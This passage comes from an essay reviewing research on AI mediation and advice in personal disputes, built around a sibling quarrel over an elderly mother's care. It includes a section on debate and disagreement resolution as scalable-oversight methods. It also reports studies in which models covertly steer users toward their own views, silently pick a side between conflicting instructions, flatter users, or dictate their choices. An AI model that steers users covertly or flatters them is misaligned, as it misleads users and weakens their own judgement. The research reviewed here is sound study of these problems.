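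The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund and 14 to keeping its review. If the seller gives 70 points to getting that review removed and 10 to each other issue, IP is 0.59. When the seller grants the refund and the buyer removes the review, their combined score on those two issues is 57 + 70 = 127. The opposite deal, with no refund and the review left up, scores 24. If the seller instead gives the 70 points to avoiding a refund, IP is about 0.01. The same two deals then score 67 and 84, so the two sides have much less to gain from a trade.

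The AI's advantage over the human mediators grew as the room for trade increased, but this trend was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). The difference in walk-aways could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Detecting a gap as small as the one between the AI and no mediator would have required roughly 800 disputes in each group.

The buyer and seller obviously disagree about a factual premise, namely whether the listing described the jersey the buyer expected. In the examples Hale and Gratch give, the AI didn't address that question and instead offered packages, such as a full refund if the buyer paid for the return and both sides updated their reviews. Their categories for mediators' messages included asking for evidence and suggesting trades, but not naming a disputed premise. Not naming it may be sensible when people can split what they're arguing over, such as the refund money or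 Maya and Tom's night calls, but Maya and Tom can't split where their mother lives.

### When to speak

An earlier project used the same jersey dispute to study timing. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), had GPT-4 read 1,782 finished arguments one exchange at a time and rate how much each needed a mediator. The average rating was 5.5 out of 10 for arguments that ended in a walk-away and 3.2 for those that ended in a deal. The researchers then showed 106 people an intervention by GPT-4 and one by an untrained human. Seventy-one thought the AI's was more likely to help, and 35 thought the human's was. Participants also rated the AI's timing higher.

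The researchers also recorded 98 new disputes with human mediators, who made no clear difference to whether people reached a deal. But in the half of disputes where the mediator's timing was closest to what a model would have chosen, 11% ended with someone walking away, compared with 29% in the other half. This doesn't show that the model's timing works, because in an easy dispute the model and the mediator may both stay silent, which counts as a close match, and the two sides would probably have reached a deal anyway.

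In *CC-Mediation*, models' timing was much worse. The study used a language model to write 1,661 conversations between people from different countries, with a conflict starting at a turn chosen in advance. Six models then read complete ten-turn conversations and tried to pick the turn where a mediator should step in, and they were right 11% to 36% of the time. Most wrong answers were too early, and asking the models to reason first made five of the six less accurate.

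The tasks differ enough to explain much of the contrast. GPT-4 read each argument as it unfolded, and the human raters could accept any sensible moment to intervene. The models in CC-Mediation had to find a single correct turn, and most of them were small or fairly old. After further training on the same kind of conversation, three of the small models were right in 92% to 98% of cases, though they may partly have learned how the model that generated the conversations writes a conflict.

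In one of the benchmark's conversations, Ryan and Mia disagree about what makes a good neighbour, and the mediator tells them that they both want a pleasant place to live, which is common ground rather than a crux. The researchers count mediation as successful if a speaker moves from dismissing another culture's view towards accepting it as equally valid. Tom could come to accept Maya's view as equally valid and still want to move their mother.

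### What to say

For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes about things like barking dogs and undelivered parcels. For each dispute, people and GPT-4o chose up to three kinds of intervention from a list of 13, which was based on a guide from Canada's Department of Justice. The list includes "identify and narrow issues", which is close to naming a crux, as well as calming people down and proposing solutions. GPT-4o most often chose to help the parties understand each other's views, share information and think realistically about what would happen without a settlement.

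In a blind comparison across 50 disputes, evaluators preferred the AI's choices of intervention in 22 and the human choices in 19, with nine ties. They showed a clearer preference for the AI's writing. When GPT-4o and a person each wrote a message for the same kinds of intervention, evaluators rated the AI's message better in 60% of disputes and at least as good in 84%. Nobody involved was a trained mediator or a native English speaker, and no disputants replied, so these results mostly show that the AI's messages read well.

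One reason the human messages scored lower was that some said who was at fault. In one dispute, B has posted a picture of A online, refuses to delete it and makes fun of A. The human mediator told B to take it down because keeping it up without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that both of them found funny, and the evaluator preferred this. GPT-4o's message is friendlier, but it treats A's objection as negotiable. A message can therefore be rated highly for tact even if it doesn't mention that one person has wronged the other.

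In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) used real quarrels from 737 Reddit threads. They split mediation into judging, in which a model identifies unfair claims and the points where a quarrel escalates, and steering, in which it writes a message to the people involved. A steering message should calm them and help them "focus on the source of their disagreement", so the task as they define it includes naming the crux.

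The researchers made a checklist for each thread and had another model score the replies of twelve models against it. The average scores were all between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10, and models that judged well also tended to steer well. But a message can score highly for being fair and calm without correctly identifying what the two people disagree about, and the researchers did not check with the people in the threads.

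Li and colleagues also used a model to simulate how the Reddit users would have replied. They report less toxic language after mediation but little change in argumentativeness. Their published table compares six mediating models without giving figures for the original threads, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If the result holds for real users, it suggests an AI can make people more polite without helping them handle the disagreement.

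### Preparing one person

Maya may talk to an assistant alone before she calls Tom. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) reports an experiment on a similar situation, in which 38 students imagined a disagreement with two flatmates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student prepared for eight to ten minutes with either a professional mediator or an AI built on GPT-4o. The AI had no information about what the flatmates wanted.

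Both groups came to trust their mediator more and became more confident of reaching a result that would suit everyone, but neither felt better prepared to understand the flatmates. The AI estimated the students' own preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

However, 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. After talking to the AI, students rated the issues an average of 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. This is only weak evidence because there were so few students, but an assistant that had the same effect on Maya would make it harder for her to give way on anything.

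In a second study, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to challenge vague answers and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" Affirmation fell to 16.8%.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator drafts statements meant to express a group's common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communicative action inspired it. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question, for instance about Brexit or immigration. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

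More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. The system took account of dissenting views and didn't simply side with the majority.

The goal of the mediator in the 2024 experiments was to maximise the group's approval, which can work against naming a crux. Maya and Tom might both approve of "Her safety and her wishes both matter" because it leaves out the question they are arguing about. A later article, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), suggests that such a system could also highlight differences that the whole group recognises, and so clarify what is in dispute before a vote or a negotiation. That would be much closer to crux naming, but the 2024 experiments did not measure it.

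Several critics questioned the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas didn't think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine gives the human participants a secondary role. MINT's *Letter in Science* (2025) summarises a letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, even though its results depend on design choices such as how it ranks statements.

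In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh raise a problem that matters even more in a family. If Maya, Tom and their mother each rated a draft and the system counted their ratings equally, the two children could outweigh their mother, even though it is her home.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, reject convergence as a goal for the most divisive moral questions, such as abortion. They built a prototype called CONSIDER, in which a user argues with an AI that presents a serious opposing view. It aims to help users understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds. The researchers describe the design and its risks but report no trial.

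They also warn against treating a move towards the middle of an opinion scale as success. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on immigration after a short chat may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the AI. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment by Walter in which six-minute conversations with GPT-4o made people's views on US support for Ukraine less polarised, and a weaker effect remained a month later. The same caution applies to this result. The researchers had also given the AI a list of arguments for moderate views, so it was persuading people rather than mediating between them.

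### Two models look for their crux

The closest test of crux-finding had AI models as the disputants. Jiang and colleagues studied scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisor. They gave two strong models difficult multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 on which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. A weaker model, the judge, then chose an answer after reading their exchange.

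In the debate version, each model had to defend its first answer for all five rounds. In the other version, disagreement resolution, each model read the other's reasoning, listed the points where they disagreed and said whose argument was stronger on each. It then kept its own answer or adopted the other's. The exchange ended when the two agreed or after five rounds.

One of their examples is a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and then say which intermediate result is correct. GPT-4o answered 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, which leads to (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. In the debate, GPT-4o defended its answer with 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. The models therefore disagree about whether a valid solution goes through 6, and even a weak judge can check GPT-4o's solution by counting the numbers in it.

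Jiang and colleagues also proved three theorems about such exchanges. The first is that consulting other models can be guaranteed to help only if at least one of them is more capable than the judge. The other two follow from how an exchange can end. Both models may settle on the right answer, both may settle on the wrong one (an "agreement trap"), or they may still disagree. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer and otherwise picks one of the two on offer, its accuracy is

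A = P(both right) + q × P(still disagree),

where q is the chance that it picks correctly when they still disagree. In a debate the models always still disagree, so A equals q, which is about one half for a very weak judge. If the models nearly always agree, A depends almost entirely on them and hardly at all on the judge, which is the second theorem.

The third theorem is that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. In the proof, β is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and both models end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β. This bound is above 1/2 only if β is below 1/16. But in the experiment, the researchers counted "high" confidence as 0.75, so even a model that was always right and always highly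 confident would have a β of (1 − 0.75)² = 1/16. The theorem shows why calibration matters, but it doesn't guarantee the experimental result.

That result is still striking. The table shows accuracy averaged over three exams, two pairs of models and two weak judges.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| The judge after two independent explanations | 57.0% |
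| The judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the answer of the stronger model in the pair | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of exam, pair and judge. The average gain was 21.3 points for one pair of models but only 4.3 for the second. For the second pair, the judge did better with two independent explanations (59.3%) than with disagreement resolution (56.5%). The advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges.

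Permission to concede, rather than the search for a crux, might explain most of the gain from disagreement resolution. The method let models change their answers and told them to look for the truth, while debaters had to defend a wrong answer to the end. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a version in which models could change their minds without first listing their conflicts.

The judge also had little to do. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in a check of 607 agreed answers, the judge accepted 605. Since the final answer was wrong 38% of the time, roughly a third of the exchanges must have ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer. Agreement between Maya and Tom would likewise be poor evidence that they had decided well for their mother.

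### Why this transfers poorly to Maya and Tom

Every question in the experiment had a known answer, and one of the two models always had it. If Maya and Tom disagree about how much their mother's wish should count, there is no known answer to score against, so an experimenter couldn't calculate a figure like the 62.1%. A third option, such as a live-in carer, might also be better than either of their positions.

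Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly. GPT-4o loses nothing by accepting Claude's answer. But if Tom concedes that the house is safe enough, he may lose the argument, his hope of a full night's sleep and some face in front of his sister. He therefore has reasons to dispute a premise he privately accepts, and the experiment included no such incentive.

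The result is more relevant when the crux is factual. If Maya and Tom disagree only about the risk of a fall, one of them is probably closer to the truth, and they might do better by comparing evidence than by defending their first estimates. An assistant could also make conceding easier, for example by asking each of them privately what would change their mind. But this is an inference from models taking exams, and people may behave differently.

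### The comparison nobody has made

No published trial seems to have compared naming the crux with giving a verdict among real people in a moral dispute. The experiments above used role-play, simulated people, outside raters, political questions or exam questions. Some people in Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiments discussed a real conflict of their own, but nobody received a reply that named the crux.

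A useful trial would recruit pairs of people, such as siblings or flatmates, who are currently disagreeing and both agree to take part. Each pair would randomly receive a verdict, a named crux, both, or a plain summary of the two sides. The researchers would need to check the crux with each person separately. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a failure meant that naming cruxes doesn't help or that the AI had named the wrong one.

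Trials would also have to follow the pairs for some months, because measuring only immediate agreement could favour the wrong reply, as the Maryland custody cases suggest. A verdict might end an argument that evening but leave the loser resentful, while naming the crux might start a harder conversation that goes better later.

An experiment would need to include both pairs who consult the assistant together and pairs in which only one person does, because a crux may help less when the other person hears it second-hand.

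## When the assistant should give a verdict

With no trial comparing crux naming with verdicts, the choice between them has to rest on argument and indirect evidence. The case for crux naming has four premises:

1. Many heated disputes turn on a premise that nobody has stated.
2. An assistant can find that premise.
3. Naming it helps the people in the dispute more than a verdict does.
4. An assistant's verdict is unreliable, or isn't the assistant's to give.

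If all four premises are true, an assistant should usually name the crux and leave the verdict to the people in the dispute. The conclusion is limited to "usually" because the first premise covers many disputes, not all.

### Testing the premises

The podcast analysis supports the first premise, since about three-quarters of the speakers' conclusions depended on something they never stated. But plenty of quarrels are about misconduct. In one Reddit post that Cheng and colleagues used, a man says he has been asking a woman out for almost two months, that she keeps dodging, and that he got a little fed up. An assistant could name a premise that might divide them, such as "dodging isn't a refusal", but presenting it as the crux would make pestering look like one of two reasonable positions. A human commenter instead told him that anything short of a yes is a no.

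Almost any quarrel has a disputed premise if one looks hard enough, so naming it is useful only when a sensible person who knew the facts could either accept or reject it. Maya and Tom's quarrel meets this condition, because people who love an 82-year-old can disagree about how much danger she may choose for herself. The surveys and chat logs don't show how many of the quarrels people bring to assistants are like theirs.

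The second premise looks weaker. When researchers planted hidden disagreements in conversations, more than half of the best model's questions failed to uncover one, and an assistant that hears only from Maya is missing much of what Tom thinks. But this difficulty counts against verdicts too. An assistant that tells Maya "Tom is right" has assumed something about the danger and about their mother's wish. If it has misread the quarrel, the verdict contains the same mistake, and the mistake is harder to see. If the assistant names the premise, Maya can at least tell it that it has misunderstood.

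The one important exception is when the verdict is the same whether or not the disputed premise is true. Suppose Tom told his mother they were going out for lunch, then drove her to the care home with a packed suitcase in the boot. He was wrong to trick her whether or not the house is dangerous, and an assistant can say so without working out why he and his sister disagree.

The third premise is harder to defend when someone has behaved badly. In the experiments with flattering and disapproving chatbots, people who heard criticism were more willing to apologise, and a neatly stated crux might have excused them. Verdicts clearly influence people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice influenced users' judgement on a moral dilemma even when it gave no argument. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to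 AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas.

But advice that persuades without giving reasons is just as persuasive when it is wrong. It also reaches only the person who reads it, so Maya would start the next phone call surer of herself, while Tom would have heard nothing he needs to answer. The third premise therefore seems plausible when both people have a reasonable case and must keep dealing with each other. It probably fails when one person has wronged the other and can't see it.

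The first half of the fourth premise, that verdicts are unreliable, has good support, because models' verdicts depend too much on who is asking. But leaving out the verdict may only hide the model's leaning. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) had six models choose a side on each of 220 contested questions. In fresh chats, a simulated user then leaned one way and asked for help thinking the question through. When the user leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view. The models also pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on public policy.

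On policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both looked neutral, reaching no overall verdict in about 88% of their replies. When they had to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Two equally reticent assistants can thus differ a great deal in how much they are holding back. (A model's "view" here means only the side it picks under a forced choice, and other language models scored the replies.)

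Models can also leave conflicts in their instructions unmentioned. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five small and mid-sized models to play two opposed characters at once, such as one who affirms people and one who challenges them, with no rule about which took priority. The models raised the conflict in 96% of replies when asked directly whether the characters were compatible, but half of their replies to an ordinary task never mentioned it. In 45% the model followed one character, and 35% of the replies that looked like compromises still leaned to one side.

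Maya's assistant has a similar conflict if its developer has told it both to support the user and to be fair to people who aren't in the chat. It might resolve this in her favour or in Tom's, and she would see only a reasonable-sounding reply. This suggests that an assistant with a clear leaning should admit it after naming the crux, for example by saying, "I lean toward Tom, mostly because of the second fall." Maya can then ask whether the second fall deserves so much weight. Stating an unreliable opinion doesn't make it more reliable, though, so none of this justifies giving verdicts.

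### Whether to take a machine's word for it

The second half of the fourth premise would apply even to an assistant with excellent judgement. Few people would object if Maya took a doctor's word about broken hips, but many feel there is a problem if she believes the move is wrong only because a chatbot told her so. Philosophers disagree about what the problem is.

Enoch, in *Moral Deference*, defends taking a moral expert's word. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that sometimes the way to do that is to defer. Suppose Maya would go wrong in four out of ten decisions like this one if she decided alone, and an adviser would go wrong in two. If she ignores the adviser, she doubles the risk, and her mother has to live with the result. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, grants that it is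 better to reach a moral truth without deferring, but points out that deferring may still almost always be right when the alternative is harmful, because otherwise one is likely to act wrongly.

These arguments hold only if the adviser is more reliable than Maya and she has some way to know that. She can assess her aunt, whose judgement she has watched for forty years. But she has little reason to defer to an assistant that would have told Tom the opposite, and she can't tell from one chat what it would have told him.

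Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, want machines that don't require users to defer to them. They compare telling someone that it is raining with pointing out of the window, which also lets the person see the rain for themselves. An "authority machine" gives people moral instructions to follow, while an "inspiration machine" helps them work out the answer. One reason to prefer the second is that understanding carries over to new cases. If Maya knows only that the move is wrong, she won't know what to do when her mother insists on driving at night. If she understands why her mother's wish matters and what might outweigh it, she can begin to work that out. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also draw on arguments that people owe it to their community to do their own moral thinking, and that good character, like a language, takes practice.

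They favour a Socratic assistant, which questions users instead of directing them. Naming the crux fits this well because it points Maya to the question and leaves her to answer it. They also observe that a pointed question can work as an instruction. An assistant that asks "Are you sure you want to leave her alone in that house?" is implying a verdict.

The Socratic view is weak in family disputes because it aims to make the user a better moral agent. Maya's mother has more at stake in where she sleeps than in her daughter's moral education, so if a plain warning would keep her safe, the assistant should give it. Questions can also feel cold. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared personas for moral assistants and found the Socratic one weak on emotional support. It recommends a warmer default that switches to Socratic questioning when users ask to explore their values.

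An assistant can also give verdicts too readily. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI, describes a pattern in which the assistant ruled on people's spending, dating and careers, sometimes over 200 or more exchanges. It told them what they "must" do without asking what they valued. Users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing and often replied "you're right" or "I'll do it". Some of the advice may have been good, but these users seem to have let the assistant judge for them.

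The assistant can give Maya its opinion and still respect her judgement. She is an adult, and withholding an opinion for her own good also puts the assistant's judgement above hers. The assistant can offer its opinion as one consideration to set beside what she knows about Tom and her mother. She needs the reason as well as the verdict, because she can't weigh a bare "he's right" against the rest.

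The four premises support a narrower conclusion. If the answer depends on a premise that reasonable people dispute, the assistant should name that premise before anything else. It should give the verdict if the answer would be the same whether or not the premise is true. A few changes to Maya and Tom's quarrel illustrate this.

### Tom's fall statistics are false

Suppose Tom says that half of all women their mother's age who live alone have a serious fall every year. He read this in a leaflet, but Maya pastes in the page, which gives the figure as one in ten. The best reply is a verdict on the figure, such as "Tom misread the leaflet. It gives the figure as one in ten." It would also be true to reply that she and Tom disagree about the risk, but that would treat a misreading as a point of view.

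The correction doesn't settle whether their mother should move, because she has already fallen twice and her own risk may be well above the average. An occupational therapist could estimate her risk. The correction may still be enough to end the disagreement if Tom wouldn't move her at a risk of one in ten. If he and Maya still disagree after accepting the therapist's estimate, the assistant should name how much the wish counts as the remaining crux.

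Presenting the two figures as rival opinions would create false balance by making two positions look equally supported when they aren't. Most of the evidence on the effects of false balance concerns journalism. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) warns that it can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read different articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

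One remedy is to quote both sides and then say where the evidence lies. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether this works. In one experiment, 393 people each read a claim about economics and the exact percentages of an expert panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. For a claim about a carbon tax, for example, 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed.

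On questions with this much agreement, readers who saw the paired comments thought the panel was more divided, even though they could also see the percentages, and were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on questions that split the panel, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed, 36% disagreed).

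The effects were modest, and Koehler mainly studied what people thought the experts believed. Still, an assistant that presented both figures evenly and only then said Tom's was wrong might leave Maya less sure than she should be. It would do better to correct Tom's figure first and not build a case for it. The minimum-wage result is encouraging for crux naming, because it suggests that presenting both sides of a truly divided question does little to distort how divided it looks.

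Models may not be especially prone to false balance on settled science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who were sceptical of it, and none moved toward treating the two sides as equal. Llama instead used roughly three times as much language asserting the consensus. No scientific consensus covers what Tom's leaflet says, so the assistant has to read the page or ask to see it.

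### Tom has been taking their mother's money

Maya now writes that she has found monthly withdrawals from their mother's account, all made by Tom. "You and Tom differ over who should manage your mother's finances" would be a terrible reply. If Tom is taking their mother's savings for himself, he is wronging her, regardless of who is right about the house.

However, the assistant doesn't know whether Tom is taking his mother's money without her agreement. He may be paying her gas bill at her request, or she may have given him the money. The assistant should give a conditional verdict that depends on a fact somebody can check: "If he took this without her agreement, it's wrong and it needs to stop. If she asked him to pay her bills, he may have done nothing wrong. You could ask her and look at what the payments were for." If their mother didn't know about the withdrawals, or seems afraid to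 discuss them, the assistant should suggest that Maya contact the bank and the local service that protects vulnerable adults, without waiting to persuade Tom.

The money also gives Maya a reason to distrust Tom's motives, since he may want the house sold. But he could still be right about the staircase, so the assistant should treat his motives as a separate question and still recommend having the house assessed.

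### One of them makes a threat

Suppose Tom has told Maya, "If you get in my way again, you'll regret it." As in the earlier case of the controlling husband, the assistant should not name the crux, because doing so would send Maya back to negotiate with someone she may have reason to fear.

The assistant should say plainly that threatening Maya is wrong, and ask whether she feels safe and whether Tom has done this before. If she is in danger, it should direct her to the police or a service for people facing abuse. It can't tell from one sentence whether Tom meant violence or a family row, but it doesn't have to decide before asking. The question would take Maya only a minute if the threat was empty, while asking her to see Tom's point of view could get her hurt if the threat was real.

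If Maya and Tom share the chat, the assistant shouldn't ask Maya to describe her fears in front of him. It can say that it won't continue with the dispute while one person is threatening the other, and that each of them can get help separately. If Maya made the threat, the assistant should tell her just as clearly that it was wrong, even though she is the one asking for advice.

None of this determines where their mother should live. Even if Tom is right that the house is dangerous, he shouldn't threaten his sister.

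### Maya wants a straight answer

Maya writes, "Don't give me both sides. Is Tom being heartless or not?" An assistant that replies that family relationships are complex has failed her. Cheng and colleagues call this indirectness and count it as a form of sycophancy, because a vague reply spares the user an unwelcome answer. On general requests for advice, models avoided clear guidance in 84% of their replies and humans in 21%. When the man who kept asking the woman out wanted to know if he was in the wrong, a Llama model began with "Not necessarily" and promised him a "neutral and empathetic perspective."

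Cheng and colleagues add that whether indirectness is appropriate depends on the context, and that in some cultures it is polite. A scorer looking for direct guidance might also mark a crux-naming reply as indirect. But a crux is a claim that Maya or Tom could reject, unlike "these situations are complicated", which is too vague to dispute or learn from.

Vagueness can also be unfair if an assistant uses it selectively. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) sets out a test based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in which a model answers questions about the same rights for different groups. A model that endorses everyone's rights should hedge equally for every group. By the same standard, an assistant would be unfair if it were blunt about brothers but tactful about sisters in family disputes.

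The best evidence on how vagueness affects people comes from a small experiment in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In it, 31 people in Korea discussed three invented dilemmas with GPT-4o, such as whether to report a friend who has confessed to a crime that an innocent person is suspected of. The model used one of three styles for each dilemma. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, then answered questions about how open-minded they had been.

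| Style | Typical line | Rise in confidence | Low dogmatism (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | "You're absolutely right!" | +9.0 | 4.09 |
| Withholding any challenge | "Whatever you choose is valid." | +8.4 | 4.29 |
| Giving pros and cons of each option | "Have you considered both sides?" | +4.7 | 5.18 |

An assistant that didn't challenge participants had nearly the same effect as one that flattered them. Most participants found the lack of challenge insincere, and one summed up the assistant's attitude as "whatever choice you make is up to you". Others took the lack of criticism as quiet approval. The style that set out pros and cons felt uncomfortable at first, but participants said it made their positions more concrete.

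Ryu and colleagues' study doesn't support giving verdicts, because none of the three styles told people they were wrong. The most successful style also withheld a verdict, but unlike the vague one, it raised considerations that participants might have preferred to avoid. So an assistant can challenge users without giving a verdict. The study had few participants, all with some experience of AI, and no real friendship was at risk. Participants changed their choice in only 3.2% of sessions, and the study can't show whether their decisions were better.

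Participants who had already made up their minds tended to want validation, while uncertain ones preferred to hear the other side. Maya's demand for a straight answer may therefore be a demand for agreement. The best reply answers the question she asked and then gives her the one she left out:

"No, nothing you've told me suggests he's heartless. He seems frightened that she'll fall again. Whether she should move is a separate question that depends on how likely another fall is and how much risk she's entitled to take. I've only heard your side, but I'd have the house assessed before moving her."

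This contains a verdict on the insult, the likely crux, and an opinion with its main limitation. If Maya presses for a ruling on the move itself, the assistant can say which way it leans and what would change its mind. It shouldn't pretend to be neutral or to have more evidence than one angry message provides.

### They differ only over the wish

In the last variant, Maya and Tom accept the therapist's estimate that the risk is one in two. Nobody has lied, stolen or threatened anyone. They disagree only about how much their mother's wish should count, so the assistant's best reply is to name that crux and explain who would be right under each answer to it.

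A flat verdict would add little here beyond the assistant's own ranking of safety and independence. In the earlier numerical example, a one-in-two risk favours moving anyone whose wish has a weight below 20. Tom gives the wish a weight of 10, and Maya, in this case, gives it 30. To declare a winner, the assistant would have to decide whether the weight should be above or below 20, which facts about the stairs can't settle.

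The first limit of conditional verdicts is that they can be nearly uninformative. In "If her wish should decide, she should stay," the conclusion mostly restates the condition. To make such a verdict useful, the assistant has to show what else each answer would commit them to. It can ask Maya the earlier question about their mother's driving, and ask Tom whether he would move her against her will after one fall or only after two. Maya or Tom may find that they don't accept their own principle once they see what it implies.

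The two halves of a conditional answer also look equally likely, which can create false balance again. This is harmless when the condition is a value on which reasonable people differ, but when it is a fact, the assistant should say how likely it is. One reply that Cheng and colleagues quote does this well by giving the verdict for the ordinary case and naming the fact that would reverse it. A user expected to get paid by a brother's business while looking after their sick mother. GPT-5 called the expectation misplaced and said that the brother had no obligation to pay unless there was a policy such as sick leave.

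A conditional answer can also get too long for Maya to finish, since one disputed premise gives two cases and three give eight. An assistant should keep only the conditions that would change the answer, and if several remain, it should ask a question instead. It also shouldn't present an indefensible premise as a condition. For example, "If a son may help himself to his mother's savings, Tom is right" would be bad advice even though the logic is valid.

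Even a good conditional verdict can leave out the person who matters most. In England and many other places, an adult who understands a decision is entitled to make it, even if it is unwise. If their mother understands that she has an even chance of a serious fall and still chooses to stay at home, neither of her children can simply move her. An assistant should tell them this outright, because it is a fact and both have been arguing as if the decision were theirs. They can still disagree about what to advise her and whether Tom should keep taking the night calls if she stays.

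## What neutrality means here and how to test it

An assistant that names the crux and leaves the decision to Maya and Tom is trying to be neutral between them. But people mean at least four things by "neutral", and a reply can be neutral in one sense and not in another:

- Equal treatment: the assistant would say the same about the quarrel if the other person had asked.
- No perceived slant: people who read the reply don't think it favours either side.
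- Inclusion: the reply covers every reasonable view.
- Approval: people on both sides think it is a good reply.

The table shows how four replies to Maya and Tom would do, assuming that theirs are the only two reasonable views.

| Reply | Equal treatment | No perceived slant | Inclusion | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom is right. She isn't safe in that house." (whoever asks) | Yes | No | No | No |
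| "This is a hard decision, and you both clearly love her." (whoever asks) | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| "Tom rightly points to two falls. Maya feels that their mother's wish should come first." (whoever asks) | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| "You're right to put her wishes first" to Maya, and "You're right to put her safety first" to Tom | No | No | No | Only of their own reply |

The blunt verdict counts as equal treatment because it sides with Tom whoever asks. The reply about love offends nobody, but leaves out what each of them thinks. The reply that reports both views leans towards Tom because it says he "rightly points" to something, while Maya only "feels" it. If the assistant tells whoever asks that they are right, Maya and Tom might both be pleased until they compare their replies.

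### Why full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system can be completely politically neutral. Even the decision to be neutral favours some values, such as tolerance and civility. The political centre isn't neutral either, because a moderate view is also a position. Staying out of a dispute helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check whether a reply was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Language models add other problems, including biased training data and raters. Because models pick words partly at random, one that is balanced on average can still lean to one side in a particular reply.

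Most of this applies to family disagreements. A month's trial in a care home may sound like a compromise between Maya and Tom, but Maya, who wants their mother to stay where she is, could reasonably see it as the first step of the move. If the assistant refuses to answer, their mother doesn't move, so Maya gets what she wants.

These arguments are strongest against neutrality of effect, because replying or not replying may change what happens to the mother. They are weaker against equal treatment. An assistant can treat people equally if it doesn't know who is asking, although any verdict it gives will still favour somebody.

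Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to do this, four of which concern a single reply. The model can refuse, talk about something related without answering, present all the reasonable views, or give a biased answer and label it as biased. They warn that presenting views equally can make weak ones look credible, which is again the problem of false balance.

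Three more approaches apply to everything one system says. In "uniform neutrality", the system gives roughly the same answer whatever it knows about the user, which is close to passing a swap test. In "reflective neutrality", each user gets a system that shares their bias. That may be defensible for political news, but in a quarrel it would mean telling Maya and Tom that they are both right. In the third approach, the developer simply discloses the system's bias. The last approach is to have many systems with different biases, which would help Maya only if she asked more than one.

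### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior". One of the Spec's principles is "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI explains as meaning that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". Naming the crux fits this principle well. An opinion with reasons can fit it too, but "Tom is right" on its own gives Maya little basis for deciding.

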